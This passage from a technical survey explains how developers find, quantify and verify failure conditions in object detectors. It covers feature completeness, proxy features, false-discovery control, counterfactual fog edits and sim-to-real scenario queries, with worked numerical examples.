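*BlueGlass* (2025) applied this method to Grounding DINO, an object detector, and inspected the 64 detections that activated each unit most. Some units responded to animals, parts of objects or people playing outdoors, although the detector's training labels did not include these categories. Another responded strongly to boxes that contained hands, so the detector may use hands as a shortcut for recognising the objects they hold. A developer could check this by switching the unit off and seeing which detections change.

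De Santis, Tong and colleagues (2026), in *Learning Concept Bottleneck Models from Mechanistic Explanations*, go further and turn a trained image classifier into a CBM:

1. A sparse autoencoder extracts candidate concepts from the classifier's activations.
2. GPT-4.1 names each one after comparing ten images that activate it strongly with ten that don't.
3. GPT-4.1 marks whether the named concept is present in up to about 1,000 images.
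4. A new layer learns to predict the named concepts from the original activations, and a simple classifier learns to predict the class from them.

The researchers include the third and fourth steps because they regard a name as only a hypothesis about what a unit does. A unit named "wheels" might respond to any round object. Retraining on GPT-4.1's marks makes the new layer fit its names better, but moves it away from what the original units represented. The method again relies on a second model, though that model now names patterns the classifier had learned.

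This approach was more accurate than earlier CBMs that used equally few concepts per prediction. MIT News' *Improving AI models’ ability to explain their predictions* reports that the researchers limited each prediction to five concepts to reduce leakage but had not solved the problem, and that ordinary models were still more accurate. The final classifier is also new, so its explanations may not apply to the original model's errors.

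More recent work tries to link concepts to regions of the image. idw's *When AI reveals what it sees* (2026) describes CFM, a vision-language model from the Max Planck Institute for Informatics. CFM divides an image into small patches and translates each patch's activations into named concepts. It can therefore show which region a concept came from, whereas an ordinary heatmap shows only the region.

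### Predicting failures without naming a cause

A developer who only needs a warning that the detector has probably failed doesn't need interpretable activations. *LFA* (Keser and Knoll, 2026) trains a small network to predict from a detector's activations whether it has missed any object in an image. The network summarises four of the detector's layers and learns how much weight to give each one. It needs ground truth for training, but can then run alongside the detector without it.

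The researchers tested LFA with two detectors on two driving datasets. LFA scored an image with a missed object higher than one without 84% of the time for one detector and 91% for the other on KITTI, and 72% and 80% on the more varied BDD100K. In all four cases, it did better than methods that used only the last layer or the detector's confidence. With the detector Faster R-CNN on BDD100K, LFA caught 97% of the images with missed objects, but its F1 score implies that almost a third of its alarms were false. Some apparent false alarms on KITTI were due to human annotators leaving out an object.

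Keser and Knoll describe the learned weights as interpretable, but the weights show only which layers were useful. On KITTI, half the weight went to the second layer, and on BDD100K, two-thirds went to the third. Knowing this might help an engineer design a better failure predictor, but not decide whether to collect images of fog or of hidden pedestrians. Giving all the layers equal weight lowered the probability for Faster R-CNN on KITTI only from 0.84 to 0.82, so the learned weights are not essential to the ranking.

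A developer could combine LFA with semantic features by running it on unlabelled recordings, tagging the images and searching for rules that describe where LFA predicts a failure. As with assertions, these rules would describe the alarms and not necessarily the errors, so the developer would still have to annotate a random sample of the images that match a rule.

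## What is lost when a scene is reduced to a few features?

Suppose a detector finds a silver car 8 metres ahead on a clear afternoon, but misses another silver car at the same distance on another clear afternoon. If distance, colour, weather and time are the only recorded features, the two scenes have identical descriptions. Any rule based on these features makes the same prediction for both scenes, so it is wrong about one of them. A better search algorithm can't fix this, because the difference between the scenes is missing from the data it searches.

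### The fewest mistakes a set of rules can make

When scenes with the same feature values have different outcomes, a set of rules can do no better than predict the more common outcome, and it will be wrong about the rest. Let *r*(*v*) be the detector's error rate on scenes with feature values *v*, and P(*v*) the share of scenes with those values. The lowest possible share of mistakes, called the floor here, is an average over all feature values:

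floor = sum over all *v* of P(*v*) × min(*r*(*v*), 1 − *r*(*v*))

Suppose half of all scenes show a near car and half show a far one, and the detector fails on 70% of the near cars and 10% of the far ones. Predicting an error for every near car is wrong 30% of the time, and predicting success for every far car is wrong 10% of the time. The lowest error rate possible for a predictor that knows only whether the car is near or far is therefore 0.5 × 0.30 + 0.5 × 0.10 = 20%.

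Now suppose that a feature nobody recorded, such as whether the car is side-on to the camera, splits the near cars into two equal groups with error rates of 95% and 45%. If the developer records it, the rules can predict success for the group with the lower rate:

floor = 0.25 × 0.05 + 0.25 × 0.45 + 0.5 × 0.10 = 17.5%

If the two rates had been 85% and 55%, an error would still have been the best prediction for both groups, and the floor would have stayed at 20%. The feature would still have been worth recording, because it would have given the developer a rule with 85% precision instead of 70%.

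The floor means little unless it is compared with the error rate of predicting without any features. In the example, the detector fails on 40% of scenes, so always predicting success would be wrong 40% of the time. Knowing the distance halves that error rate. In the fourth scenario by Kim and colleagues, the detector failed on 10.4% of scenes, so the floor there can't exceed 10.4% even if the features are useless.

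### Features that nobody recorded

Kim and colleagues lacked a relevant feature in their second scenario, where one car hides another at a junction. GTA-V sometimes added pedestrians close to the camera that were not in the scenario program, and the detector often reported them as cars. The researchers could not remove the pedestrians or get any data about them.

If the detector finds both cars but also reports a pedestrian as a third, its F1 score is 4 / (4 + 1) = 0.8. An image counts as correct only above 0.8, so this one mistake is enough to label it incorrect. Two scenes with the same cars, weather and time could therefore have different labels. This may be why the best failure rule raised the error rate less in this scenario than in the other three.

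The researchers planned to switch to a simulator with deterministic control and named CARLA as an example. But Foster, Hierons and colleagues (2025) report in *Using Causal Inference to Test Systems with Hidden and Interacting Variables* that CARLA has a similar problem. Its pedestrians move at random even if the user fixes the seed, the number that normally makes random choices repeatable. If one pedestrian walks onto the point where another should appear, CARLA doesn't create the second one, and it doesn't record how many pedestrians it did create.

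Foster and colleagues show that a developer can sometimes estimate the effect of one feature even if another is missing. Suppose the developer wants to know how many false boxes each pedestrian in view causes, but unrecorded traffic affects both counts. The developer can use the number of pedestrians requested in the settings as an instrument, meaning a variable that is unrelated to the traffic and affects the false boxes only through the pedestrians in view. If requesting ten more pedestrians puts four more in view and adds 0.8 false boxes, each pedestrian in view adds 0.8 / 4 = 0.2 false boxes, assuming the effects are linear. This removes the bias that traffic causes in the estimated average effect, but it doesn't lower the floor, because the developer still can't tell which scenes had heavy traffic.

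Test results can vary even when every feature of the scene stays the same. *Delta Debugging for Cyber-Physical Systems with Flaky Test Executions* (2026) attributes different results from identical tests to parallel processes, fluctuating computing times and communication delays. *Detecting and Mitigating Flakiness in REST API Fuzzing* (2026) cites a study in which about a third of the driving scenarios run in CARLA were potentially "flaky", meaning that their results could change from run to run. These findings concern whole driving systems, in which a small difference early in a run can grow, so a detector that processes one rendered image should vary less.

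Developers can measure this variation by repeating a scene with the same settings. If three out of ten runs fail, predictions based on even a complete list of the settings will be wrong about 30% of the time at best for that scene. Repeating scenes is slow, however. The driving scenarios in the study by Foster and colleagues took about 13 minutes each on average, and the longest took more than two hours.

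The simulator can also be a missing feature. In *Simulator Ensembles for Trustworthy Autonomous Driving Systems Testing* (2025), the same lane-keeping model on the same road failed in two simulators and passed in a third.

### Features that stand in for others

A rule can also be accurate for the wrong reason. In Kim and colleagues' first scenario, the success rule "*x* coordinate at least −198.1" stood in for a distance of at least about 11 metres from the camera, which was at *x* = −209.1. The researchers chose this rule for its precision, although distance was also one of the features.

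This only works at that camera position. In the second scenario, the camera was at *x* = 123.8. Every car near it has an *x* coordinate far above −198.1, so the rule would predict success even for a car 5 metres away. In another, the camera was at *x* = −576.5, and a car would have to be more than 370 metres away to satisfy the rule. A rule based on distance would at least mean the same thing in all three scenarios.

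Distance can be a proxy for another feature, such as occlusion. *Occlusion for Free* (2026) reports that occluded pedestrians in its KITTI test data were 16.9 metres away on average, compared with 13.2 metres for visible ones. Its detector missed 27% of largely occluded pedestrians and 3% of visible ones. A rule about distant pedestrians would therefore cover some errors that were due to occlusion.

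A developer can separate two such features by holding one roughly constant. The study did this by comparing pedestrians within distance bands such as 10 to 20 metres. Across all distances, a heavily occluded pedestrian had a 0.62 probability of being farther away than a fully visible one. Within the bands, that probability fell to between 0.46 and 0.59, close to the 0.5 expected by chance. The study's own occlusion score still distinguished the two groups with a probability of about 0.9 in every band, so it was not just measuring distance.

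Other stand-ins are harder to recognise. Kuznietsov, Schweickard and Peters (2024), in *Methodology for an Analysis of Influencing Factors on 3D Object Detection Performance*, trained random forests to predict which pedestrians six detectors would miss in nuScenes. For the lidar detector PointPillars, the wind direction relative to the car moderately influenced the forest's predictions. The wind itself is unlikely to have caused the misses. The weather data came from the nearest weather station and stayed the same throughout each 20-second recording, so the wind may simply have helped the forest tell recordings apart.

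Kuznietsov and colleagues also warn that several models can predict errors equally well while relying on different features. For PointPillars, the forest that predicted its errors relied most on the length of the pedestrian's box, whereas speed and posture stood out in statistics that considered one feature at a time. Agreement between several methods is therefore better evidence than one accurate forest, though it doesn't prove that a feature causes the errors.

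A rule may also stop working when the developer replaces the detector. *Learning Capability Boundaries of Vehicle Perception under Adverse Weather* tested three detectors on the same road images with artificial fog, rain, snow and darkness. At 62.5% of the 4,201 weather settings, at least one detector met the required F1 score and at least one did not. Predicting a detector's results from another detector's limits gave the wrong answer 34.5% of the time, compared with 0.95% when using its own limits.

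Kim and colleagues caution that, in fields other than driving, reducing an image to a few features could produce an "under-determined representation" with no noticeable patterns. A developer would at least notice the lack of patterns. Stand-in features are more misleading because they do produce a pattern, which disappears only when the camera, the road or the detector changes.

### The cost of adding features

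Recording more features keeps more of the scene but divides the data further. Suppose a developer has 1,000 cases, and every feature has five equally common values. The table shows how many cases match a rule that fixes one value for each of its features. The last column gives the 95% margin of error for an observed error rate of 20%.

| Features in the rule | Possible combinations | Cases per combination | Margin of error |
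|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 5 | 200 | ±6 points |
| 2 | 25 | 40 | ±12 points |
| 3 | 125 | 8 | ±28 points |
| 4 | 625 | 1.6 | Too few cases to estimate |

The margins come from a standard formula that *Explaining Unreliable Perception in Automated Driving* uses when it presents rules as evidence of safety:

margin = 1.96 × √(error rate × (1 − error rate) / number of cases)

The formula is only a rough guide with eight cases, since 20% minus 28 points is below zero, but it does show that eight cases can prove little. If the true error rate were 20% for every combination, about seven of the 125 would still show errors in at least half of their cases by chance.

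Extra features can also make the floor look lower than it is. Suppose the detector fails on 40% of the 1,000 cases, and three features have nothing to do with the failures. The true floor is 40%. But if the developer predicts the more common outcome in each group of eight cases with the same feature values, and counts mistakes on those same cases, the apparent floor is about 34%. With five irrelevant features it is about 7%, because most cases then have a combination of values that no other case shares. To avoid this, the developer has to count mistakes on cases that weren't used to choose the predictions.

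The number of distinct cases may also be smaller than it appears. Kuznietsov and colleagues had about 6,000 samples, but these came from only 150 recordings, each with constant weather. Three weather features with five values each would leave about one recording per combination. Similarly, the 5-to-10-metre band in *Occlusion for Free* contained 26 detections of heavily occluded pedestrians, but only ten people.

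Recording many features does not help if their values hardly vary. The nuScenes data included visibility, but the lowest value was 6.3 kilometres, and haze usually means visibility below 4 kilometres. Kuznietsov and colleagues found that weather had little influence in their study, and they attribute this mainly to this lack of variety.

### Measuring how complete a set of features is

One practical way to measure how completely the named features describe a scene is to check how much predictions improve with information beyond those features. *Learning Capability Boundaries of Vehicle Perception under Adverse Weather* made this comparison on 6,676 images from 40 drives, predicting for each image whether a detector would reach an F1 score of 0.65 under various combinations of fog, rain and low light.

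| Information used | Correct predictions |
|---|---|
| Detector, weather setting and drive | 66.0% |
| Detector, weather setting and the clear image | 74.0% |
| The same, plus results for similar images from the drive | 77.8% |
| The same, plus four tests on the image itself | 82.0% |

The weather setting and the drive left out something important that was visible in the image. The 34% error rate in the first row is an upper estimate of the lowest error rate possible with the same information, because a better method might make fewer mistakes.

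Even a detailed description of the scene may not be enough to predict when a model will fail. *Knowledge-Guided Failure Prediction* (2026) tested predictors of when the object detector YOLOv8 would miss safety-critical objects. Predictors that used only a separate vision model's representation of the scene did worse than one that also used YOLOv8's activations. Those activations contain information about how YOLOv8 processes the image, which a description of the scene lacks.

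For concepts inside a model, *On Completeness-aware Concept-Based Explanations in Deep Neural Networks* (2019) introduced a completeness score. It measures how accurately a model's predictions can be recovered from a set of concepts alone. Feng, Moshkovitz and colleagues (2024), in *An Axiomatic Approach to Model-Agnostic Concept Explanations*, proved that for one yes-or-no concept and two outcomes, the main part of this score is

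½ + ½ × sum over both concept values of P(value) × |average outcome for that value|

where the outcomes count as +1 and −1. If +1 stands for an error and −1 for a success, the average outcome is 0.7 − 0.3 = 0.4 for the near cars in the example above and −0.8 for the far ones. The formula gives ½ + ½ × (0.5 × 0.4 + 0.5 × 0.8) = 80%, which is one minus the floor of 20%.

Kůr, Kukučka and colleagues (2026), in *A Unifying Framework of Concept-based Explainable AI with Completeness Guarantees*, extend the idea to numerical outputs, such as the score a classifier gives each class. Their model completeness error is the smallest average difference between the model's outputs and anything that could be calculated from the concepts. Nobody can try every possible calculation, but the researchers prove an upper limit:

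completeness error ≤ *L* × reconstruction error

The reconstruction error measures how well the concepts reproduce the model's activations, and *L* is the largest factor by which the rest of the model can amplify a change in those activations. If *L* is 2 and the reconstruction error is 0.3, the completeness error is at most 0.6.

Kůr and colleagues tested the limit on the image classifier ResNet-50 with sets of 5, 25 and 50 concepts. The error in outputs rebuilt from the concepts never exceeded the limit. It was only about a quarter of the limit, or a tenth when the concepts came from an earlier point in the network. A low limit therefore guarantees that little is missing, but little may be missing even when the limit is high. The researchers also stress that a complete set of concepts isn't necessarily understandable. Fifty unnamed patterns could reproduce a classifier's outputs well without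 giving a developer anything to act on.

A different test is to remove concepts and see whether the model's behaviour changes. *Concept-Based Abductive and Contrastive Explanations for Behaviors of Vision Models* (2026) searches for the smallest sets of concepts that preserve a behaviour when all the others are erased, and for the smallest sets whose removal changes it. For instance, if "wheels" and "road" were enough to keep the output "truck", the remaining concepts would not be needed to explain that output.

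A concept bottleneck model's accuracy can be a misleading measure of how complete its concepts are. Some versions add a side channel, an extra path that carries information from the image to the prediction, bypassing the named concepts (*Quantifying the Accuracy-Interpretability Trade-Off in Concept-Based Sidechannel Models*, 2025). *Towards Reasonable Concept Bottleneck Models* (2025) describes one that kept nearly the same accuracy after the researchers removed up to 55% of its concepts, because the side channel compensated. To find out what the concepts contribute, a developer has to measure accuracy with the side channel switched off.

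Side channels can also interfere with debugging. Marcou, Espinosa Zarlenga and Laguna (2026), in *Residual Stochastic Concept Bottleneck Models*, point out that correcting a concept often leaves the side channel unchanged, which weakens the correction. Their model learns how the concepts and the side channel vary together, so correcting one also updates the other. It made better predictions than the alternatives when concepts were missing, and corrections still worked.

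### Failures that need the raw data

Some failures barely show up in named features. Sensor faults are a partial exception, because a program can measure some of them. *Explaining Unreliable Perception in Automated Driving* adds image properties such as blur and contrast to features such as weather and time of day, so one of its rules can describe a clear day on a city street with a contrast of 0.67. But a single number for the whole image might not reveal a smear on the lens that covers one pedestrian.

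Fine texture is harder to put into words. *InspectVLM* (2025) tested a vision-language model on thin surface cracks on wind turbines. The model drew boxes that were inaccurate or far too large, or reported damage that didn't exist. The word "crack" applies equally to the cracks a model finds and those it misses, which may differ by a few pixels of contrast. Adversarial patterns, which an attacker designs to fool a model, are an extreme case. If the attacker changes each pixel too slightly for a person to see, the model's output changes but every semantic feature stays the same.

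Timing errors occur between sensors. *Hardware-triggered Time Synchronization of Roadside Multi-lidar, Multi-camera Measurement System* (2026) found that the lidar and camera data from a roadside system with three cameras matched best with delays of 30, 50 and 65 milliseconds. A car travelling at 20 metres per second moves 1.3 metres in 65 milliseconds. A rule learner might then produce a rule linking the model's errors to fast cars, although the timing caused them. In *CATS-V2V* (2025), matching the lidar and camera data separately for each object, instead of by the recorded timestamps, raised the share of objects whose boxes overlapped with an IoU of at least 0.5 from 39% to 59%.

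The error may also be in the ground truth. Penquitt, Klees and colleagues (2026), in *Object Detection Benchmarks are Incomplete*, had people relabel four well-known datasets. The number of objects rose by 60% in KITTI and by 40% in the part of COCO they examined. Some of KITTI's increase comes from regions that the original dataset deliberately excluded from scoring. The missing boxes amounted to 2.4% of KITTI's original labels and 7.3% of COCO's when counting only objects at least 40 pixels in size that the annotators strongly agreed on.

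Most of the objects missing from the labels were small, hidden or crowded together, so missing labels can produce a convincing but false rule. If annotators skipped many distant cars, a detector's correct detections of those cars count as false positives, and a search could yield the false rule that the detector reports nonexistent cars at long range. On KITTI, the average precision of the detector Grounding DINO rose from 29.2 to 39.4 with the new labels, probably because many of its supposed false positives were real objects.

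Software can't yet find these label errors reliably. The most successful method that Penquitt and colleagues tested listed the detector's false positives in order of confidence. At its best setting on KITTI, 57% of the cases it flagged were real label errors, and it found 62% of all label errors, so someone still has to look at the images.

A developer should return to the raw data when repeated runs of the same scene disagree, or when a rule depends on something that can't plausibly affect the detector, such as a map coordinate. The developer should also do so if the floor stays high on new scenes after adding every feature that seems relevant.

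A developer can find missing features without inspecting every image. The most informative images are pairs with the same feature values but opposite outcomes, because whatever distinguishes them is missing from the feature list. In Kim and colleagues' second scenario, a few such pairs would probably have been enough to reveal the pedestrians. If the two images look the same to a person, the developer can compare their pixel values, sensor timestamps and labels.

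## How can a developer check that a rule names a real weakness?

A search through enough rules will nearly always return some that look like weaknesses. Before spending money on a repair, a developer can test a rule on data the search didn't use, change the named feature while keeping the rest of the scene fixed, look for the same failure in real recordings, and retrain the model on cases that match the rule. The later checks take more work, but they rule out explanations that the earlier ones can't.

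### Ruling out chance

Nine features with two values each give 18 rules with one condition and 144 with two, and Gannamaneni and colleagues scored all 162. If none of these features affects the detector and the developer tests every rule at the usual 5% level, each rule has a 5% chance of passing by luck. On average, about eight rules will then pass (162 × 0.05 = 8.1), and the developer could list them as weaknesses that the detector doesn't have.

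The simplest protection is to hold out some of the data before the search. The search can try any number of rules on the rest. The developer then tests only the best few on the held-out data, where a lucky fit to the search data no longer helps them. With five rules and no real weaknesses, the expected number of false alarms falls from 8.1 to 0.25. Each recording has to go entirely into one part, because neighbouring video frames are nearly identical and would carry the same coincidence into both. In a simulator, the developer can generate new cases instead, as Kim and colleagues did with 500 regenerated images.

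The test on held-out data usually gives a p-value, which is the probability of a result at least this extreme if the rule were unrelated to the errors. For example, if a detector fails on 20% of all cases, a rule might pick out 100 held-out cases with 30 errors. A random group of 100 would contain 30 or more errors about 1% of the time, so the p-value is about 0.01.

Running even five tests makes a false positive more likely than running one. The strictest common remedy, the Bonferroni correction, divides the 5% significance level by the number of tests, but with many rules it also discards a lot of real weaknesses. False-discovery control is more lenient and limits the expected share of false rules among those the developer keeps. The standard method, which Benjamini and Hochberg published in 1995, sorts the rules from lowest to highest p-value and gives each a limit of rank × 5% / number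 of tests. The developer finds the last rule whose p-value is within its limit, then keeps that rule and every rule before it.

| Rule | p-value | Limit | Kept at 5% each | Kept by Benjamini–Hochberg | Kept by Bonferroni |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.001 | 0.01 | yes | yes | yes |
| B | 0.008 | 0.02 | yes | yes | yes |
| C | 0.025 | 0.03 | yes | yes | no |
| D | 0.045 | 0.04 | yes | no | no |
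| E | 0.300 | 0.05 | no | no | no |

The method's guarantee holds for independent tests and for some kinds of dependence. Rules often overlap, as "hat" and "hat and young" do, so a cautious developer can use a stricter version whose guarantee holds for any dependence. With five tests, the stricter version divides each limit by 1 + 1/2 + 1/3 + 1/4 + 1/5 ≈ 2.28, which leaves only rules A and B.

If there is too little data to set any aside, the developer can repeat the whole search a thousand times, shuffling the "correct" and "incorrect" results among the recordings before each search. The best rule from each search shows how good a rule can look by luck.

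A weakness can have a small p-value and still be too minor to matter. If a rule picks out 25,000 cases, an error rate of 21% instead of 20% will easily pass a significance test, but few developers would change their plans because of it.

### Changing one thing at a time

A rule can hold on new data and still name the wrong feature. For example, it may name distance when occlusion causes the errors, because the two often occur together. To test whether fog causes a detector's errors, a developer can add fog to a scene and keep everything else the same, so that differences in traffic, road or camera can't explain a change in the result.

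This comparison also needs fewer images. Suppose a detector fails on 20 of 200 clear images and on 50 of the same images with fog. Fog turns 35 successes into failures and 5 failures into successes. If fog made no difference, changes in either direction would be equally likely, and at least 35 of the 40 changes would be from success to failure in fewer than one in a million experiments. The 160 images with unchanged results don't affect this test.

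In *3DB*, Leclerc, Salman and colleagues (2021) introduced a tool that automates such experiments with rendered 3D objects. They used it to test ResNet-18, an image classifier trained on the photo collection ImageNet. In one test, they gave eight objects, such as a teapot and a hammer, the skin of seven animals, such as a zebra and a crocodile. The classifier then got right only 5% to 10% of the images it had recognised with the original surface. The shape, position and lighting were the same, so the surface must have caused the errors.

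Another test began with the observation that the classifier recognised a coffee mug less often when the inside was visible. Leclerc and colleagues noticed that mugs in the training photographs usually contained coffee, and suspected that the classifier relied on the coffee. They rendered the mug with different mixtures of water, milk and coffee. Only 20.7% of the viewpoints gave the same prediction for all liquids. Coffee made "coffee mug" most likely, while adding water shifted predictions towards "bucket". One researcher got from the suspicion to this result in less than a day.

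Changing one feature while holding the others fixed shows its effect only under those fixed conditions. The classifier usually recognised an orange at double size, but failed when the enlarged orange appeared in front of one brightly lit mountain landscape. A developer who tested size against a single background could easily have missed this failure.

ResNet-18 is an old model, but the method works for current detectors too. *Learning Capability Boundaries of Vehicle Perception under Adverse Weather* edits 7,481 real photographs from KITTI instead of rendering scenes. To add fog, it estimates the distance *d* in metres to every point in the photograph and lets through this share of the light:

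share = e^(−0.06 × *s* × *d*)

Here *s* is the strength of the fog, from 0 to 1. At half strength, 74% of the light from a car 10 metres away reaches the camera, but only 22% from a car 50 metres away. Adding fog doesn't move the cars, so the human-drawn boxes remain valid.

| Detector | F1, clear | F1, half-strength fog and lowest light |
|---|---|---|
| YOLO11s | 0.782 | 0.643 |
| Faster R-CNN | 0.734 | 0.663 |
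| RT-DETR-L | 0.699 | 0.667 |

The best detector in clear weather became the worst of the three. Fog and darkness both changed between these two columns, so comparing them can't separate the two effects. The study could separate them because it also varied each condition on its own, in nine steps. Testing every combination of three conditions at nine levels each takes 729 runs per detector, but choosing each run based on earlier results reduced this to about 69 on average.

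### When the edit causes the error

Fog can be added with a formula that is easy to check, but no simple formula turns a red car blue or a summer street into a snowy one. Developers increasingly use generative models for such edits. *Apollo World* (2026), a system that generates driving scenes, changes the weather from a text prompt while keeping the other vehicles and the road signs in place. Its rain makes the road reflective, hides distant structures in spray and thins out the lidar's returns from the wet road. Because these changes occur together, an error in the scene can be attributed to rain as a whole, and a developer who suspects reflections would need an edit that changes only them.

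A generative edit can also change things it was meant to leave alone. Yin, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Benchmarking Semantic Segmentation Models via Appearance and Geometry Attribute Editing*, call this "edits leakage". For instance, recolouring an object can alter details around its edges, and a model may then fail because of the edges rather than the colour. They restrict each edit to the object's outline and filter out poor images. As part of the filtering, a second segmentation model marks regions to exclude from the evaluation. This could also remove genuine failures if the second model performs poorly on the same regions.

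*Domain shift-robust object detection with GenAI image editing* (2026) describes cruder faults in edited pictures of vehicles, including invented vehicles, altered outlines and a missing gun barrel. The study discards such images, partly because a detector trained on them could learn to recognise the artefacts. *Causal-Adapter* (2025) found that replacing a word in the instruction with a synonym could also decide whether an edit succeeded. If an edit meant to add fog has no visible effect, an unchanged error rate doesn't show that the detector copes with fog.

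A developer can check generated images for artefacts by running models on them that already work well on real photographs. *SceneCrafter* (2025) did this with its generated street scenes, and a segmentation model behaved much as it did on real ones. That makes gross artefacts unlikely, but the check could miss a small one on a single car.

A sham edit is a more direct control. The developer runs the picture through the generative model in the same way, but asks for the weather the picture already shows. If the detector fails on 10% of the original photographs, 14% after the sham edit and 30% after the fog edit, then editing alone accounts for 4 percentage points of the increase and fog for about 16.

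### Does the failure occur outside the simulator?

A detector may fail on a simulated car because of how the simulator draws cars. Leclerc and colleagues checked for this kind of problem by rebuilding simulated scenes in a real room. For each object, they chose five scenes that the classifier got right in simulation and five that it got wrong, then photographed the real object in the same position. The classifier's results on the photographs matched its results in simulation in 85% of cases. If the simulation had been uninformative, about half would have matched. Agreement was lower for metal objects such as the hammer, whose reflections are hard to simulate.

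Rebuilding a road junction is much harder. *Querying Labelled Data with Scenario Programs for Sim-to-Real Validation* (Kim, Shenoy and colleagues, 2022) proposes searching existing recordings for the scenario instead. The developer writes the conditions of the simulated failure as a Scenic program, finds real images that match it and runs the detector on them.

Here a label lists the objects in an image with their positions, directions and types. A label matches a program if the program could have generated it, however improbable it is. Features that appear in only the label or only the program don't count, and the image may show objects that aren't in the program. But each object in the program must match a different object in the image.

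One program in the paper puts the camera car on a road and a second car 4 to 10 metres in front of it. The second car must be outside any intersection.

Suppose the label lists the camera car, car B 7 metres ahead of it and car C 25 metres ahead. The algorithm checks for a match using an SMT (satisfiability modulo theories) solver, a program that determines whether any values of the unknowns make a set of logical and arithmetic conditions true.

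1. The solver checks whether the camera car's position lies inside the road's outline on the map, and whether its direction agrees with the road's.
2. The algorithm tries car C as the second car. The solver needs a distance *r* with 4 ≤ *r* ≤ 10 and *r* = 25, and reports that none exists.
3. The algorithm tries car B. Now *r* = 7 satisfies the conditions.
4. The solver checks car B's direction, and the algorithm checks that car B isn't in an intersection. If both checks succeed, the label matches.

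The algorithm checks one feature at a time and replaces each with its known value before moving to the next, because solving a single formula with all these conditions would take too long for realistic scenes.

The definition is so strict that if the program puts the second car exactly ahead of the first, a real car 20 centimetres to the side wouldn't match. For the experiments, the researchers wrote tolerances into the programs, such as a metre to either side and 15 degrees of rotation.

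They tested the algorithm on 700 street images from nuScenes and five scenarios, such as two vehicles crossing in front of the camera car. Three people searched the same images and agreed on 49 matches. The algorithm found all 49 and another 20. Of those 20, 12 were matches that the people had missed and 8 were mistakes, caused by labels that placed a pedestrian in an intersection instead of on the pavement beside it. About 88% of the algorithm's 69 results were correct.

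The algorithm took 7 to 40 minutes per scenario, or at least 68 minutes for all five, while each person took about an hour. It saves human work, but it did not save time on this small collection. The researchers had also removed images with more than four objects. The number of ways to pair the program's objects with those in an image grows very quickly with the number of objects, so busy streets take much longer.

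### Matching behaviour over time

Some failures depend on how a scene develops. In 2025, Kim and colleagues extended the query to recordings in which every moment has a label. The labels now include each object's behaviour, such as following a lane or standing still. In their main example, a car follows its lane, then changes lane to avoid a stationary car. The program doesn't fix when the car changes lane, but it requires the car to react at a distance between 1 and 15 metres.

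The algorithm translates each object's behaviour into a state machine, a diagram of states and the conditions for moving between them. At every time step, the SMT solver finds which states are possible, and the algorithm removes those that contradict the recording.

| Step | Distance | Possible in the program | Recorded behaviour |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 20 m | follow lane | follow lane |
| 1 | 14 m | follow or change lane | follow lane |
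| 2 | 10 m | follow or change lane | change lane |
| 3 | 6 m | follow or change lane | change lane |
| 4 | 1.4 m | follow or change lane | follow lane |

At least one possibility remains at every step, so the recording matches. If the car had changed lane at 20 metres, none would have remained and the algorithm would have rejected this stretch. The developer sets how many consecutive steps must match. With only one step, almost any recording would qualify.

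The researchers prove that the algorithm answers "yes" if and only if the labels match the program for the required number of steps. The proof assumes that the translation into state machines is correct, and it covers only a part of the Scenic language in which behaviour depends on the current moment and not on earlier events. If the labels are wrong, the proof guarantees nothing about the video.

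In a test with four scenarios and five clips for each, the algorithm was right on 16 of the 20, GPT-4o on 12 and Claude 3.5 on 9. The algorithm averaged 0.06 seconds per query, compared with 41 seconds for GPT-4o and 6 for Claude 3.5. The comparison favours the algorithm because it received the positions of all objects, while the language models had only the video and also had to point out the right objects. Both language models date from 2024, and 20 clips are too few to measure a difference of four reliably. The algorithm's mistakes again came from the labels. A separate model had labelled the behaviours, and in one clip it changed a car's label from turning left to turning right halfway through the turn.

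The running time grew roughly in proportion to the length of the recording, but exponentially with the number of objects. With eight objects in both the program and the recording, there are 40,320 possible pairings, and the query exceeded its 10-second limit.

Neither study ran a detector on the matching images, so they show that the search works but not how often simulated failures recur on real roads. A developer who does so has to interpret the result carefully. For example, nuScenes labels don't include car models, so a query for Kim and colleagues' earlier rule about a nearby Pranger would return nearby cars of every kind. If the detector handled them well, the simulator might have been misleading, or the failure might depend on the model of car.

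The number of matches also matters. If a query returns seven images and the detector gets all of them right, its true failure rate on such scenes could still be as high as 35%, but the result would be strong evidence against a simulated failure rate of 87%. If the query returns nothing, the collection lacks that scenario, and the developer knows what to record next.

### Searching driving logs with generated programs

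Writing a Scenic program for every question takes expertise. *RefAV* (Davidson, Ramanan and Peri, 2025) instead uses a language model to translate a plain-English description into a search program. The program is built from a set of 28 ready-made functions, such as "turning" or "changing lanes", and filters the tracks of all objects in a driving log. To compare methods, the researchers assembled 10,000 descriptions for 1,000 logs, each 15 to 20 seconds long.

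They scored each method from 0 to 100 on how well it found and followed the right objects while the description was true.

| Method | Tracks from a perception model | Human-labelled tracks |
|---|---|---|
| Keep every object of the right class | 19.2 | 21.4 |
| Compare camera images of each object with the description, using CLIP | 17.2 | 24.6 |
| Run a program written by a language model | 50.1 | 64.8 |

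The programs did far better than the other two methods, though they lost about 35 points even with human-labelled tracks. While building the collection, the researchers saw language models make two common mistakes. A model asked for bicycles in front of a car might write a program that finds cars in front of bicycles. A program for cyclists riding against traffic might check only that they face the camera car, and so include cyclists riding correctly on the other side of the road.

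The 28 functions also didn't cover weather or lighting, which appear in many rules about perception. In *AutoMine Solution for AV2 2026 Scenario Mining Challenge*, Cao, Zhao and colleagues (2026) added functions that query a vision-language model about weather, colour and occlusion. These additions and more robust versions of the existing functions raised their score from 24.0 to 31.5. Their system then runs each program on real logs, summarises the results and has the language model correct the program, which added another 2.5 points. Their final entry came third with 36.4, and the winner scored 38.5. These scores don't seem comparable with those from 2025, since a basic version with the same source of tracks and a newer language model scored only 22.1.

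Automatic correction can change the condition a developer is trying to test, because one of its repairs is to loosen a threshold so strict that the program finds nothing. If the rule is "closer than 5 metres" and the correction changes 5 to 15, the search will return clips, but they no longer test the rule. The developer should therefore read the final program and watch some of the clips.

As with assertions, a developer can't search for objects that the perception model missed, because those objects have no tracks. To study missed pedestrians, the developer needs human labels or tracks from a stronger model.

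### Retraining as a test

If a rule names a real weakness, training on more cases that match it should improve the model. Fremont and colleagues applied this idea to an aircraft-taxiing system, from finding the first failures to retraining the model. The original system often failed to keep the plane near the centreline, particularly in the early morning, when the plane's own shadow was in view, and where another runway crossed its path.

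The researchers gave each run a score in metres, which was negative if the plane broke the 1.5-metre limit. The worst failures were near the intersection, where the typical score was about −30. In the simulator's images, the centreline and edge markings disappeared there, which may explain the failures.

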